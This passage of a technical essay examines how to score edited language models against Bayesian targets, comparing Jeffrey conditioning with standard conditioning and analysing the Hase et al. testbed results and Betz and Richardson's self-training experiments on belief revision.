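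The testbed's edit weights combine elements of both readings. The weight that reaches 0.95 is a final credence expressed as a number of observations. A fixed weight of 1,000 measures strength, but it isn't a fixed likelihood ratio, because its effect on the odds depends on the earlier observations. In the example, 227 observations raise the odds on Princeton from 1/12 to 19, a factor of 228. If the person's ten education sentences had all named Princeton, the same 227 observations would raise the odds from 11/2 to 119, a factor of about 22. Treating the edit request as a source of constant reliability would require applying a fixed likelihood ratio directly.

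A language model can express 80% confidence by giving a sentence a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability of 1 to a sentence that ends "I am 80% sure of it", as Hase and colleagues also discuss. Raising the probability of the first sentence to 0.95 may leave the confidence the model states in words unchanged. The sentences in the testbed have no words for confidence, so the model's confidence can be read only from their probabilities.

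### The source of the new credence

A common complaint about Jeffrey's rule is that it shows what follows from a credence of 0.95 but leaves out the hardest step, which is showing why the credence should be 0.95. Jeffrey accepted this. He thought that a listener who recognises Gielgud's voice has a good reason to be 90% sure, and isn't irrational for being unable to put that reason into words.

That reply works better for human perception than for a benchmark. The testbed involves no perception, and nothing in the corpus supports the experimenters' choice of 0.95 as the threshold over 0.9 or 0.99.

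The choice turns out to matter little as long as the threshold is high and sets a final credence. The difference between the Jeffrey target and the standard target for any related fact A is

$$Q(\text{not } E)\,\bigl[P(A \mid \text{not } E) - P(A \mid E)\bigr]$$

The part in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the two targets differ by at most 0.05 when the credence in E is at least 0.95. In the school example they differ by 0.029. The most probable occupation can change only if the two leading occupations among Princeton graduates are within about five percentage points of each other. A test that scores only the top answer would therefore give almost the same results with either rule.

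No such limit applies to a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1, because the final credence then depends on the prior. In the example, the target moved by 0.22. Deciding whether "95%" is a final credence or the strength of a source matters much more than deciding whether the final credence should be 0.95 or 1.

### Evidence that the source was wrong

Rigidity causes a different problem when later information undermines the edit. Suppose the report about Princeton came from a website, and let D be the claim that the website is a hoax. Before reading the report, a person would regard D as irrelevant to where this graduate studied, so P(D | Princeton) = P(D | not Princeton).

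Now the person reads the site and raises their credence in Princeton to 0.95 by Jeffrey's rule. Rigidity keeps both conditional credences the same, so they are still equal and D is still irrelevant. If the person then learns that the site is a hoax, their credence in Princeton stays at 0.95, when it should fall back to about 0.077. The philosophers David Christensen and Jonathan Weisberg are associated with objections of this kind, which concern how the support for a belief depends on background assumptions.

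One reply is that the person used the wrong partition. Reading the site changed the connection between the hoax and the school, so rigidity did not hold for "Princeton or not" once D was included. A partition with four alternatives (Princeton or not, hoax or genuine) can represent this change. After the person reads the site, most of the probability for Princeton is in the alternative where the site is genuine, and learning that it is a hoax removes that support. Standard conditioning in the larger space gives the same result if the space includes both hoaxes and genuine sites.

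The reply is correct, but it makes the rule less appealing. Jeffrey wanted a rule for people who can't describe their evidence, and this repair requires them to list in advance everything that might later discredit that evidence.

A model that counts sentences has a simpler remedy, because it can store the edit separately from the conclusions drawn from it. If the edit's source turns out to be worthless, subtracting the edit's 227 observations returns the credence in Princeton to exactly 1/13. The testbed doesn't need this yet, since its sentences have no sources and no edit request withdraws another. An experimenter who added retractions would have to decide whether the reference model subtracts the old edit or treats the retraction as new evidence against it.

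### The order of edits

With Jeffrey's rule, the result of two updates can depend on which comes first. Updates with virtual evidence give the same result in either order, as Jacobs notes, because each update multiplies the odds by a ratio and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

The testbed can produce both kinds of behaviour, depending on how the experimenter sets the weight. Suppose there are two edit requests for the same person, one for Princeton and one for Yale. If each has a fixed weight of 1,000, their order makes no difference, because the model just adds 1,000 to each of two counts. Princeton and Yale each end up with a probability of about 50%.

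If each edit instead gets the smallest weight that raises its probability to 95%, the later edit ends up with the higher probability. After the Princeton edit has added 227 observations, the Yale edit needs more than 4,000 to reach 95%, and Princeton drops to just under 5%. In the reverse order, Princeton finishes at 95% and Yale at just under 5%. Swapping the edits changes their weights because the second weight depends on everything that came before it.

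Some philosophers regard the order dependence of Jeffrey's rule as a defect, because the order in which someone receives two pieces of evidence shouldn't affect what they conclude. The objection assumes that both orders contain the same evidence. But a voice that raises a listener's credence from 50% to 90% would not raise it from 5% to 90%. If the final credence stays the same while the starting credence varies, the evidence must vary too. The order doesn't matter when the likelihood ratios are held constant instead.

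Jacobs suggests that sensitivity to order may be an advantage in a model of human thinking, since people react differently to the same information in a different order. For edits, whether order should matter again depends on the purpose of the request. Two conflicting witnesses should leave a reader undecided whichever spoke first, which favours fixed strengths. If a developer corrects a fact in March and again in June, the model should keep the June version.

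Hase and colleagues reset the reference model after each test case, so their results don't depend on order. To test a sequence of edits with their 0.95 rule, an experimenter would have to decide whether the second edit's weight should take account of the first edit. If it does, the targets follow the most recent request. If the experimenter calculates every weight from the original corpus and adds them, the order of the edits doesn't affect the targets, but conflicting facts no longer reach 0.95.

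### Learning a fact and changing it

An edit request can either report a fact that was true all along or describe a change in the world, such as an athlete moving to a new position. Conditioning is the right operation for a reported fact, and intervention is the right one for a change imposed from outside. Intervention sets a variable to a value and removes its dependence on whatever normally determines it. In causal models, the resulting probability is written P(A | do(E)), to distinguish it from P(A | E).

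Conditioning on a fact and intervening to make it true can give very different answers. Suppose half of all students are interested in design. Of these, 80% attend an architecture school and 70% become architects, whichever school they attend. For the other students, the corresponding figures are 20% and 10%. Learning that a student attended an architecture school raises the probability that they are interested in design from 0.5 to 0.8, so the probability that they become an architect is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Assigning a randomly chosen student to the school leaves the probability of interest at 0.5, so the probability that they become an architect is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

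In the testbed, an upstream property such as place of education has no causes, such as an interest in design, so intervening on it cuts no links. P(architect | Princeton) and P(architect | do(Princeton)) are therefore both 0.10. The same holds for uncertain edits. The target is 0.129 whether a 95% credence comes from learning or from a change that has a 95% chance of having happened. If a language model reaches this number, we can't tell from the test which way it is treating the edit.

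Edits to a downstream property would distinguish an intervention from a report. In the example, learning that the person is an architect should lower the credence in Princeton from 7.7% to 1.2%, because few Princeton graduates are architects. Making the person an architect should leave it at 7.7%, since a new job doesn't change where anyone studied. The formula that Hase and colleagues give for upstream credences counts only sentences about the upstream relation. Editing someone's occupation therefore has no effect on the credences about their school, which is correct for an intervention but not for a report. Their test of a related fact about the same subject measures only how upstream edits affect downstream properties.

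Another difficulty is that once the school is certain, the person's own occupation sentences have no effect on the target. Seven sentences calling this person an architect make no difference, because the reference model, like the generator, uses one set of occupation rates for all graduates of a school. Real people usually have a settled occupation, and someone who learns that a well-known architect went to Princeton instead of Harvard has no reason to doubt that she is an architect. If she had actually gone to a different school, though, she might well have had a different career. For real people, then, the large drop in "architect" looks more like the result of changing a person's past than of learning about it.

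## Scoring an edited model against the posterior, and the results

After an edit, the reference model assigns a probability to each related fact, such as the 0.129 for "architect" in the earlier example. Scoring an edited language model against that probability requires the language model's credence in the same claim. But a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not claims, so an experimenter has to decide how to calculate a credence from token probabilities.

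### Reading a credence from a language model

In the testbed, the simplest way to measure the probability a model gives a fact is to enter the start of a basic sentence, "Mira Holt occupation", and take the probability that "architect" comes next. If an object's name takes several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it. This measurement is cleaner in the artificial language than in English because every object has exactly one name. In English, a model might split its probability between "architect", "an architect" and "a designer of buildings".

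The experimenter can also use the true/false sentences, entering "Mira Holt occupation architect is" and taking the probability of "true". A coherent model would assign about the same probability with either method.

Neither reading covers confidence that a model states in words, such as "I am 80% sure of it". Hase and colleagues point out that consistently measuring only token probabilities or only stated confidence wouldn't solve this, because nobody knows which of the two a given model uses to express uncertainty. They suspect that training on human ratings shifts uncertainty from token probabilities into words, or leads models to leave it out.

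How a model's probabilities are read can change a result considerably. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. They asked the model whether a given label was right and, separately, whether it was not right. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. The sum was off by 0.293 on average when they read the probabilities from the model's first token, and by 0.122 when they had the model write its probabilities down.

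Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a general definition of credence for language models. (All four authors also worked on the testbed, and they revised this paper in November 2025.) Their starting point is the probability that a model answers "yes" to "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim. This figure is too low as it stands, because the model can also agree by saying "sure" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing. The total is still too low if the model sometimes avoids the question. They therefore divide it by the combined probability of agreeing and disagreeing:

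$$\text{cr}(p) = \frac{\text{as}(p)}{\text{as}(p) + \text{ds}(p)}$$

Here as(p) is the total probability of replies that assent to p, and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.50 to "yes", 0.10 to other forms of agreement, 0.14 to "no", 0.01 to other denials and 0.25 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is the share of agreement among the replies that answer the question, which is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80, although the probability of "yes" is 0.50. Hofweber and colleagues also suggest a shortcut that counts only "yes" and "no", which gives 0.50/0.64, or about 0.78.

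Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite certain that p" when they define a model's credence, even though these are clearly ways of agreeing. A model should say that it is certain only if its credence is high, so its statements of confidence can be checked against its credence. If those statements also helped determine the credence, the check would be partly circular. Under this definition, a model that always gives the same answer and adds "I am 80% sure of it" fully believes the answer and misreports its confidence. The definition covers only what a model reveals in its answers, and they accept that it would fail for a model that lies.

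The true/false reading in the testbed comes close to this definition. "True" and "false" are the only ways to agree or disagree, and Hase and colleagues found that the model easily learned to give the two words probabilities that add up to 1. Their main scores, however, use the probability of the object as a continuation.

Hofweber and colleagues also ask whether a language model ought to be coherent at all. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is meant to match its training data, including any contradictions in the data. Coherence becomes a fair requirement once the model is also meant to be truthful, for example because its developers rewarded truthful answers or deliberately trained it on true texts.

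The language model in the testbed meets neither condition. It learned only to predict text, and the experimenters had put false sentences in its training corpus. So by the standards of Hofweber and colleagues, it isn't irrational when it departs from the posterior. The scores measure how far an editing method's result is from one that developers would want, which is useful to know whether or not the model has beliefs.

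### How the scores work

Hase and colleagues use three kinds of score. Generative accuracy is the share of prompts on which the language model's output is the object that the reference model considers most probable. The probabilistic coherence score is the mean absolute difference between the two models' probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| p_\theta(o_i \mid s_i\, r_i) - p_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid s_i, r_i) \right|$$

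Here p_θ is the language model's probability for object oᵢ after the subject and relation, p_ref is the reference model's probability for the same claim, and n is the number of test sentences. Despite its name, the score measures error, so lower is better. Absolute error works here because the target is itself a probability, so a model scores best by matching it. It would be a poor choice for comparing forecasts with yes/no outcomes because it rewards exaggeration. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance would do best on average by saying 100%.

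A language model can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If the reference model gives "architect" a probability of 0.60 and the language model gives it 0.94, the language model's top answer is right, but its probability is off by 0.34.

The logical coherence score compares the language model only with itself. Write t(A) for the probability it gives to "true" after the sentence A. Hase and colleagues measure the average gap between the two sides of each of these equations:

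| Score | Equation |
|---|---|
| True/false | p_θ(o given "s r") = t("s r o") |
| Not | t(A) = 1 − t(not A) |
| And | t(A and B) = t(A) × t(B) |
| Or | t(A or B) = t(A) + t(B) − t(A) × t(B) |

They describe all of these as basic axioms of probability, but the equations for "and" and "or" hold only if A and B are independent. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to the claim that someone studied at Northgate and 0.7 to the claim that she is an architect. If the model treats the two claims as independent, "and" should get 0.49. If it treats them as always true or false together, "and" should get 0.7. The laws of probability allow any value from 0.4 to 0.7, so a coherent model could have an error of up to 0.21 on this pair.

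The assumption is usually reasonable because Hase and colleagues pick B at random, so B is seldom related to A. A stricter test would avoid the assumption by checking that "A and B" never gets a higher probability than either A or B alone, and that t(A or B) equals t(A) + t(B) − t(A and B), using the model's own probability for "A and B".

An uninformative model that gave "true" a probability of 0.5 after every sentence would have an error of 0 on "not", because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, and an error of 0.25 on both "and" and "or". Li and colleagues similarly warn that a model whose answers are all close to 0 or 1 has little room to violate the rule for "not", so it looks more coherent than a model with less extreme answers.

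### The 2024 experiment

Hase and colleagues trained a 12-layer language model with 83 million parameters, a scaled-down version of the open model Mistral-7B. Training covered 1 billion tokens, about five passes through the corpus, and took roughly 24 hours on one GPU. The trained model gave the right answer for more than 90% of the 100,000 facts. It had also memorised the sentences with logical words, though it doesn't seem to have learned what those words mean.

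They edited the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to selected weight matrices. They used the smallest possible rank, one, so the addition to a matrix W is the product of a column vector b and a row vector aᵀ:

$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

ROME also makes a change of rank one, and earlier studies had found LoRA competitive with it. For each edit, Hase and colleagues took 40 training steps to raise the probability of the new object after the subject and relation. The artificial language has no paraphrases and no "is" relation, so they trained each edit on a single sentence, with no equivalent of ROME's extra safeguards, such as its penalty on "Space Needle is a".

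The evaluation used 5,000 test cases. Half of the edit requests repeated the correct fact from the corpus, and half contradicted it. Each case tested the edited fact, another fact about the same subject, and facts about a different subject. The reference model was updated by the 0.95 rule and reset after each case.

One edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied from "scions" to "san salvador university". In the invented world, this should change her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model gave the new university a high probability but did not change its answer about her occupation. It also still did not treat the sentence saying she studied there as true.

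The averages in the June 2024 version of the paper follow the same pattern. Each cell gives the value before and after the edit.

| Generative accuracy (higher is better) | Edited fact | Same subject, other fact | Other subject, same relation | Other subject, other relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| Downstream answer should change | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
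| Edit fixes a model error | 0.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.95 |

| Probabilistic coherence score (lower is better) | Edited fact | Same subject, other fact | Other subject, same relation | Other subject, other relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 0.23 → 0.05 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.24 |
| Downstream answer should change | 0.20 → 0.04 | 0.34 → 0.59 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 0.34 → 0.34 |
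| Edit fixes a model error | 0.26 → 0.05 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.23 |

The edits always succeeded on the edited prompt and hardly affected facts about other subjects. The remaining error of 0.05 on the edited fact is about the size we would expect if the model gives the new object a probability of almost 1 when the target is close to 0.95. LoRA only pushes the probability up, and nothing in the method stops the increase at the target.

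### Comparison with a model that never moves

The fall from 0.97 to 0.01 probably occurred because the correct answers changed while the model's answers stayed the same. The edit is less likely to have destroyed knowledge that the model used to have.

The figures before the edit must use the reference model's answers before the edit. If they used its answers after the edit, the unedited model could not score 0.96 on the edited facts, since half of the requests contradict the corpus it had memorised. The downstream figure of 0.97 therefore means that the unedited model gave the old answer in 97% of the downstream cases. Hase and colleagues selected these cases because the edit changes the reference model's answer, so the old answer is always wrong after the edit. A model that never changed its downstream answers would then have an accuracy of at most 0.03.

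The edited model's 1% falls in that range. This result shows that the edits did not propagate to the model's answers, but it doesn't show that they made the model worse. A method that left the model unchanged would do equally well on these downstream facts.

The same reasoning explains the average over all edits. If accuracy stayed the same wherever the downstream answer should not change, the fall from 0.93 to 0.76 implies that the answer should change in about 18% of cases (0.17/0.96), or roughly 900 of the 5,000. The average depends heavily on the number of such cases, and with twice as many, the same model would have scored about 0.6. Hase and colleagues favoured cases where they expected a change, so we can't infer from the average how often an ordinary edit would leave a downstream answer wrong.

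Accuracy on the edited fact rises by only 0.04, from 0.96 to 1.00, but this understates the edit's effect. An unedited model would have scored only about 0.5 against the new answers, because about half of them differ from the corpus, so the edit raised accuracy on this prompt by about 50 percentage points.

The rise in probabilistic error from 0.34 to 0.59 is harder to interpret, because the score can rise by the same amount whether or not the model's probabilities change. The table shows three invented cases for a single claim, such as "Grace Stone Coates occupation Hollywood producer".

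| Case | Reference model | Language model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model doesn't move | 0.60 → 0.35 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.34 → 0.59 |
| Language model moves half as far as it should | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.94 → 0.69 | 0.34 → 0.59 |
| Language model moves exactly as far as it should | 0.60 → 0.35 | 0.94 → 0.69 | 0.34 → 0.34 |

The first two cases have identical errors, although the edit propagated halfway in one and not at all in the other. Accuracy can't distinguish them either, because the old occupation is still the language model's top answer in both. The reported results are therefore compatible with shifts in probability too small to change the answers.

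The error can also fall without any propagation. If a language model assigns a claim a probability of 0.35 both before and after the edit, and the reference model's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.35, the error drops from 0.25 to 0.

A fuller report would give the change in each model's probability as well as the final gap between them. For a related claim A, the experimenter would compare

$$\Delta_{\text{LM}} = p_\theta^{\text{after}}(A) - p_\theta^{\text{before}}(A) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Delta_{\text{ref}} = p_{\text{ref}}^{\text{after}}(A) - p_{\text{ref}}^{\text{before}}(A)$$

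If an edit leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, Δ_LM is 0 for every claim, so the mean absolute difference between the two changes equals the average size of the reference model's change. An editor whose error is no lower than this has propagated nothing useful. The final gap still matters because a language model can change by the right amount and end up at the wrong probability, as in the last row of the table.

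### The gap before the edit

Before any edit, the language model's probabilities for basic facts differed from the reference model's by an average of 0.20 to 0.34, depending on the group of test cases. In the group where the downstream answer should change, the initial error of 0.34 was larger than the 0.25 that came with the edit.

The gap also appears for people whose facts Hase and colleagues did not edit. In that group, the error for the corresponding fact about a different subject was the same 0.34, both before and after the edit. Accuracy on that fact was 0.98, so the model almost always gave the most likely answer, but its confidence in that answer was far from the reference model's. A test that counted only right answers would have missed this.

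Either model could cause the mismatch, since the reference model's prior also moves its probabilities away from the corpus frequencies. The published averages don't show whether the language model was usually overconfident or underconfident.

In either case, the error after an edit includes the gap that existed before it. Even a method that moved every probability by exactly the right amount would leave that gap in place. To bring the error near 0, a method would also have to correct the model's general calibration, but an edit is only meant to install the new fact.

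### Edits that correct the model's own mistakes

Hase and colleagues criticise the usual practice of testing editors by replacing true facts with false ones. Developers mostly want to fix errors, and earlier research found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. Hase and colleagues therefore report separate results for facts the language model had failed to learn from the corpus.

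The editor corrected every error on the edited prompt, raising accuracy on these facts from 0.00 to 1.00. The starting value is 0 because the facts were selected from those the model got wrong. Accuracy on the same subject's other fact fell from 1.00 to 0.97, and accuracy on facts about other subjects rose by 0.02.

The group probably contains only around 100 cases, because the language model was wrong on 4% of the edited facts (200 of 5,000) and only about half of the requests state the correct fact. The drop from 1.00 to 0.97 may therefore amount to three wrong answers.

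These results are encouraging about fixing errors, but they provide little evidence about propagation. The language model's answers about the other fact were already right before the edit, so it only had to keep them, and a model that never changed those answers would do the same. The model got every one of these facts right while being wrong about the edited one, which suggests that it had memorised the two separately. A harder test would use errors that had also led the model to a wrong downstream answer, and check whether correcting the error also corrected that answer.

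### Logical coherence before and after

The logical coherence scores hardly changed, with one exception.

| Logical coherence score (lower is better) | True/false | Not | And | Or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.21 → 0.21 |
| Downstream answer should change | 0.38 → 0.53 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.22 |
| Edit fixes a model error | 0.33 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.20 → 0.20 |

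The true/false score got worse because the edit changed only one of the two probabilities being compared. After an edit, the language model gives the new object a probability close to 1 when it completes the basic sentence. The average gap between that probability and the one it gives "true" after the same claim is 0.52. If the gap nearly always has the same direction, the probability of "true" averages a little under one half, which is about as good as answering "true" or "false" at random.

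This is the clearest failure in the experiment because it doesn't depend on the reference model. Whatever the prior or edit weight, a model that completes "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university should also label that sentence true, whereas the correct response for her occupation is a matter of degree.

The starting value of 0.40 is also high. The labels in the corpus exactly match the proportions in the basic sentences, so a model that had learned both would have a gap close to 0, at least for objects that the corpus mentions with that subject. Many requests name an object that never appears with the subject. For these, the model had no labelled example and would have had to generalise.

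On "not" and "and", the language model did worse than a model that always gives "true" a probability of 0.5, which would score 0 on "not" and 0.25 on "and". On "or", it did slightly better than 0.25. Part of the poor performance comes from the corpus, where sentences with logical words have no noise and so don't fit the noisy frequencies of the claims they contain. The scores therefore don't show how well a model of this size could handle "and" or "not" if its training text were consistent.

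Size alone doesn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues took first-token readings from Qwen3.8-27B, a model more than 300 times larger, and these missed the rule for "not" by 0.293. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model rejected both a statement and its negation. Qwen's questions were very different from the smaller model's, so the two results don't show which model is better. Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe trained to answer with calibrated probabilities, missed the rule by only 0.064 on the same questions as Qwen.

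### Editors since 2024

These results come from one small model and one editing method. Hase and colleagues present them mainly as a demonstration of how such a test could work, and say a larger language model might do better. They also recommend controlling for the amount of computation each editor uses when comparing editors. As of October 2026, there appear to be no published results for any other editor on this benchmark.

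*BeliefShift* (2026), which studies how language models track changes in a user's opinions, cites the paper for the argument that current editors lack consistency and locality. The experiment's results fit the claim about consistency but not the one about locality, since facts about other subjects barely changed. *PropMEND* (2025) also cites the paper. Its method trains a second network specifically to make edits propagate, so it would be a natural candidate for the testbed.

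Other evidence on newer editors comes from different tests. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) inserted 2,000 facts, in batches of 100, into two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, and the test prompt is then "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that completes this with "English" has learned to produce the word after her name without learning the fact. The paper's subtitle describes the success of model editing as illusory. The paper's test resembles the "not" score in the testbed but doesn't require probabilities.

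Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared ways of changing what a model believes. They found that synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated documents that treat the new fact as true, often but not always produces genuine belief. Prompting and mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights directly, did not. The 2024 experiment used only 40 training steps on a single sentence, so training on a varied set of documents could conceivably give a better result on the testbed. The generated documents would have to leave out the new occupation, because otherwise the language model could learn the downstream answer directly instead of inferring it from the edit.

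Edits may also do more damage elsewhere than they did in this experiment, where correcting errors left facts about other subjects intact. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used another synthetic world and tested direct recall, logical inference and inference over several steps. Correcting an error with ROME lowered accuracy on both related and unrelated facts. False edits did more harm the further the new fact was from the old one. The paper repeated these tests with MEMIT and two other editors to confirm the pattern.

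More recently, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) applied several classic editing methods to the latest models and then used those models as ordinary chatbots. It reports that the edits generalised unexpectedly well, contrary to the prevailing view that such methods mostly overfit to the edited sentence. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because current chatbots differ from the 83-million-parameter model in size and training, and can write several sentences before they answer. But it does mean we can't assume that the 1% would carry over to them. Checking whether their probabilities also move by the right amount would require a target like the reference model's posterior.

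## Bayesian targets taken from the model's own prior or from tasks posed in the prompt

A Bayesian target can also come from the language model itself instead of an outside reference model. Before the edit, experimenters measure the probability the model assigns to a related fact given the new one, and use that conditional probability as the target. Or they can pose a small problem in the prompt, such as estimating a coin's bias from a series of flips, and calculate the right answer themselves. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) similarly distinguishes cases where the experimenters have fully specified how the evidence arises, so the correct posterior is exact, from cases where they have to build it from the model's own probabilities.

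An outside posterior tests whether an edited model ends up with the right credence, while a target computed from the model's own prior tests only whether the model updated its credences consistently. A problem posed in the prompt tests whether a model can reason from the evidence given there, and usually involves no edit.

### Models trained on rankings

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, tested language models against the models' own prior. They used an artificial language that can only describe rankings. It has 200 constants and two predicates, R and S. "a R b" means that a comes before b, and "a S b" means that a comes after b. If a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. Swapping R for S negates a sentence, so the language can deny a claim without a word for "not".

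Fifteen simulated authors wrote the 100,000 texts in each corpus. They shared a ranking of between 5% and 75% of the items, and each author extended it at random. No author contradicted themselves, but they disagreed with each other about items outside the shared ranking. Betz and Richardson generated 60 such corpora and trained one T5 model from scratch on each. T5 is a standard design for language models that fill gaps in text.

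To measure a credence, they hid the predicate and took the probability that the model filled the gap with R:

$$\text{Bel}(a\,R\,b \mid x) = P_{\text{model}}(\text{gap} = R \mid x,\ a\ \text{gap}\ b)$$

Here x is any text before the sentence. An empty x gives the model's unconditional credence, and setting x to a new fact E gives its credence conditional on E without changing any weights. Betz and Richardson obtained their target by conditioning in this way.

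The models were not coherent after this first round of training. One check was whether the credence in "a R c" was at least the credence in "a R b" times the credence in "b R c". Some models failed more than 15% of these checks. The suspected cause is that training combines the views of authors who disagree. Suppose three authors rank three items as abc, bca and cab. Two put a before b and two put b before c, but only one puts a before c.

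The same example shows that a rational person can fail this check. Someone who gives each of the three rankings a probability of 1/3 is coherent, yet their credence in "a R c" is 1/3, which is below 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that the check is not a law of probability. Their other checks are more closely tied to the laws of probability. One, for example, follows from the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities, and the models initially did poorly on it too.

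### Self-training and the new evidence

Betz and Richardson then trained each model on its own text for 300 steps. At each step, they built 200 prompts from sentences to which the model gave high credence and generated five texts from each prompt. They kept sentences from the higher-scoring texts, hid the predicates, and trained the model to fill them in. For every ten of these sentences, they added four from the original corpus. They repeated the process four times per model, which gave 240 self-trained models. Self-training made the models' credences more coherent on most measures.

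Next came the evidence, a single sentence that contradicted the shared ranking. Some of these sentences had more consequences than others. If the shared ranking is abcdef, putting d before c just swaps two neighbours. Putting f before c also conflicts with the positions of d and e. Betz and Richardson introduced the evidence in four ways:

| How the new sentence E entered training | Self-training | Result |
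|---|---|---|
| In 20% of the prompts for generating text | On | Models accepted E and partly adjusted related credences, with little loss of coherence |
| Added to text the model had just generated | On | Very similar |
| Added to text based on the model's beliefs before E | Off | Credences lost all information, and transitivity errors more than quadrupled |
| On its own | Off | Models accepted E but became highly incoherent |

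They tracked the related credences with three measures, each a Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over a sample of up to 1,024 sentences φ:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{KL}_{\text{syn}} &: \ \text{Bel}_t(\varphi) \ \text{ against } \ \text{Bel}_t(\varphi \mid E)\\
\text{KL}_{\text{dia}} &: \ \text{Bel}_t(\varphi) \ \text{ against } \ \text{Bel}_{\text{prior}}(\varphi \mid E)\\
\text{KL}_{\text{cond}} &: \ \text{Bel}_t(\varphi \mid E) \ \text{ against } \ \text{Bel}_{\text{prior}}(\varphi \mid E)
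\end{aligned}$$

The subscript t marks the current training step, and "prior" is the model's average credence over the 50 steps before the evidence. KL_dia tests standard conditioning by comparing the model's current credences with its prior credences given E. KL_cond tests rigidity, which is whether the conditional credences have stayed the same. KL_syn only tests whether E is settled under the model's current credences.

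With self-training on, KL_syn and KL_dia both fell after the evidence arrived, though KL_dia fell somewhat less. The conditional credences also drifted, so part of the agreement in KL_syn came from the model changing what it took E to imply. None of the measures settled near zero, and Betz and Richardson describe the models as noisy Bayesian agents at most. Results also varied widely between runs, even when the model was the same and the pieces of evidence had similar numbers of consequences.

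KL_syn is useful only alongside checks that the model still holds informative beliefs. If every credence fell to 0.5, with or without E in the context, KL_syn would be exactly 0 even though the model's beliefs had lost all their information. The unconditional credences did collapse in this way when Betz and Richardson added the evidence to text based on old beliefs.

### How the evidence spread

The training procedure explains much of the propagation. When E is in the prompt, the model writes sentences that reflect its credences given E. Betz and Richardson then take these sentences out of their context and train the model on them one at a time. This pushes the model's unconditional credence in each sentence towards its credence when E is present, which is what KL_syn and KL_dia measure. The model therefore works out some of E's consequences in its generated text and then learns them as separate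 facts, so accepting E does not have to change the related credences by itself.

*Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, DebateLab@KIT's plain-language summary of the research, similarly describes a process in which the model writes down its beliefs and what follows from them, then reads the result.

This doesn't fully explain why adding E after generating the text worked about as well. One possibility is that once the model had accepted E, later prompts included E or similar sentences, since the prompts came from the model's strongest beliefs.

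The comparison with self-training turned off is also confounded, because training on E alone removes both the generated text and the reminders from the original corpus. The model might have become incoherent because it trained repeatedly on one sentence, rather than because it didn't generate consequences. Betz and Richardson suggest a cleaner comparison for future work, in which a program with fixed rules generates the text instead of the model.

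Their method would suit the testbed of Hase and colleagues. After an edit changes Mira Holt's school, the model could be prompted with the new school to generate sentences about her occupation, then trained on those sentences. The experimenters wouldn't have to supply the new occupation, so a correct answer would have to come from what the model had already learned about the school's graduates.

### Evidence that the model only partly accepts

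Betz and Richardson assume that E is certain. In practice, a model accepts E gradually over many training steps. Standard conditioning sets the wrong target while acceptance is partial, so the target should come from Jeffrey's rule instead.

Suppose a model's prior credence in some sentence φ is 0.9 given E and 0.2 given the negation of E. If it follows Jeffrey's rule exactly at every step, its credences and its KL_dia score (in bits) are:

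| Credence in E | Credence in φ by Jeffrey's rule | KL_dia |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.865 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

This model makes no mistakes, yet it scores poorly until it has almost fully accepted E. A model that jumped to 0.9 while its credence in E was still 0.5 would score perfectly, although it had moved too far. A falling KL_dia can therefore mean that the model is accepting E, drawing better inferences from E, or both.

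The models eventually accepted E almost completely, so the final scores are not much affected. But Betz and Richardson report that the signs of Bayesian learning were clearest right after they introduced the evidence, when acceptance was still changing. A correction would be easy because, in their language, the negation of E is just E with the other predicate. They could measure each model's prior credence given that negation, then use the current credence in E to calculate a Jeffrey target at every step.

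### A consistent model can still be wrong

A model can follow its own prior and still be wrong about the data. In the earlier example, a person's school changes to Princeton, and here we treat the new school as certain. The corpus supports a probability of 0.10 that a Princeton graduate is an architect. Suppose the language model had learned this badly, so that before the edit its credence in "architect" given Princeton was 0.60, and its unconditional credence that this person was an architect was 0.63.

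| Edited model's credence in "architect" | Gap from its own prior | Gap from the outside posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (follows its own prior) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 (matches the corpus) | 0.50 | 0 |
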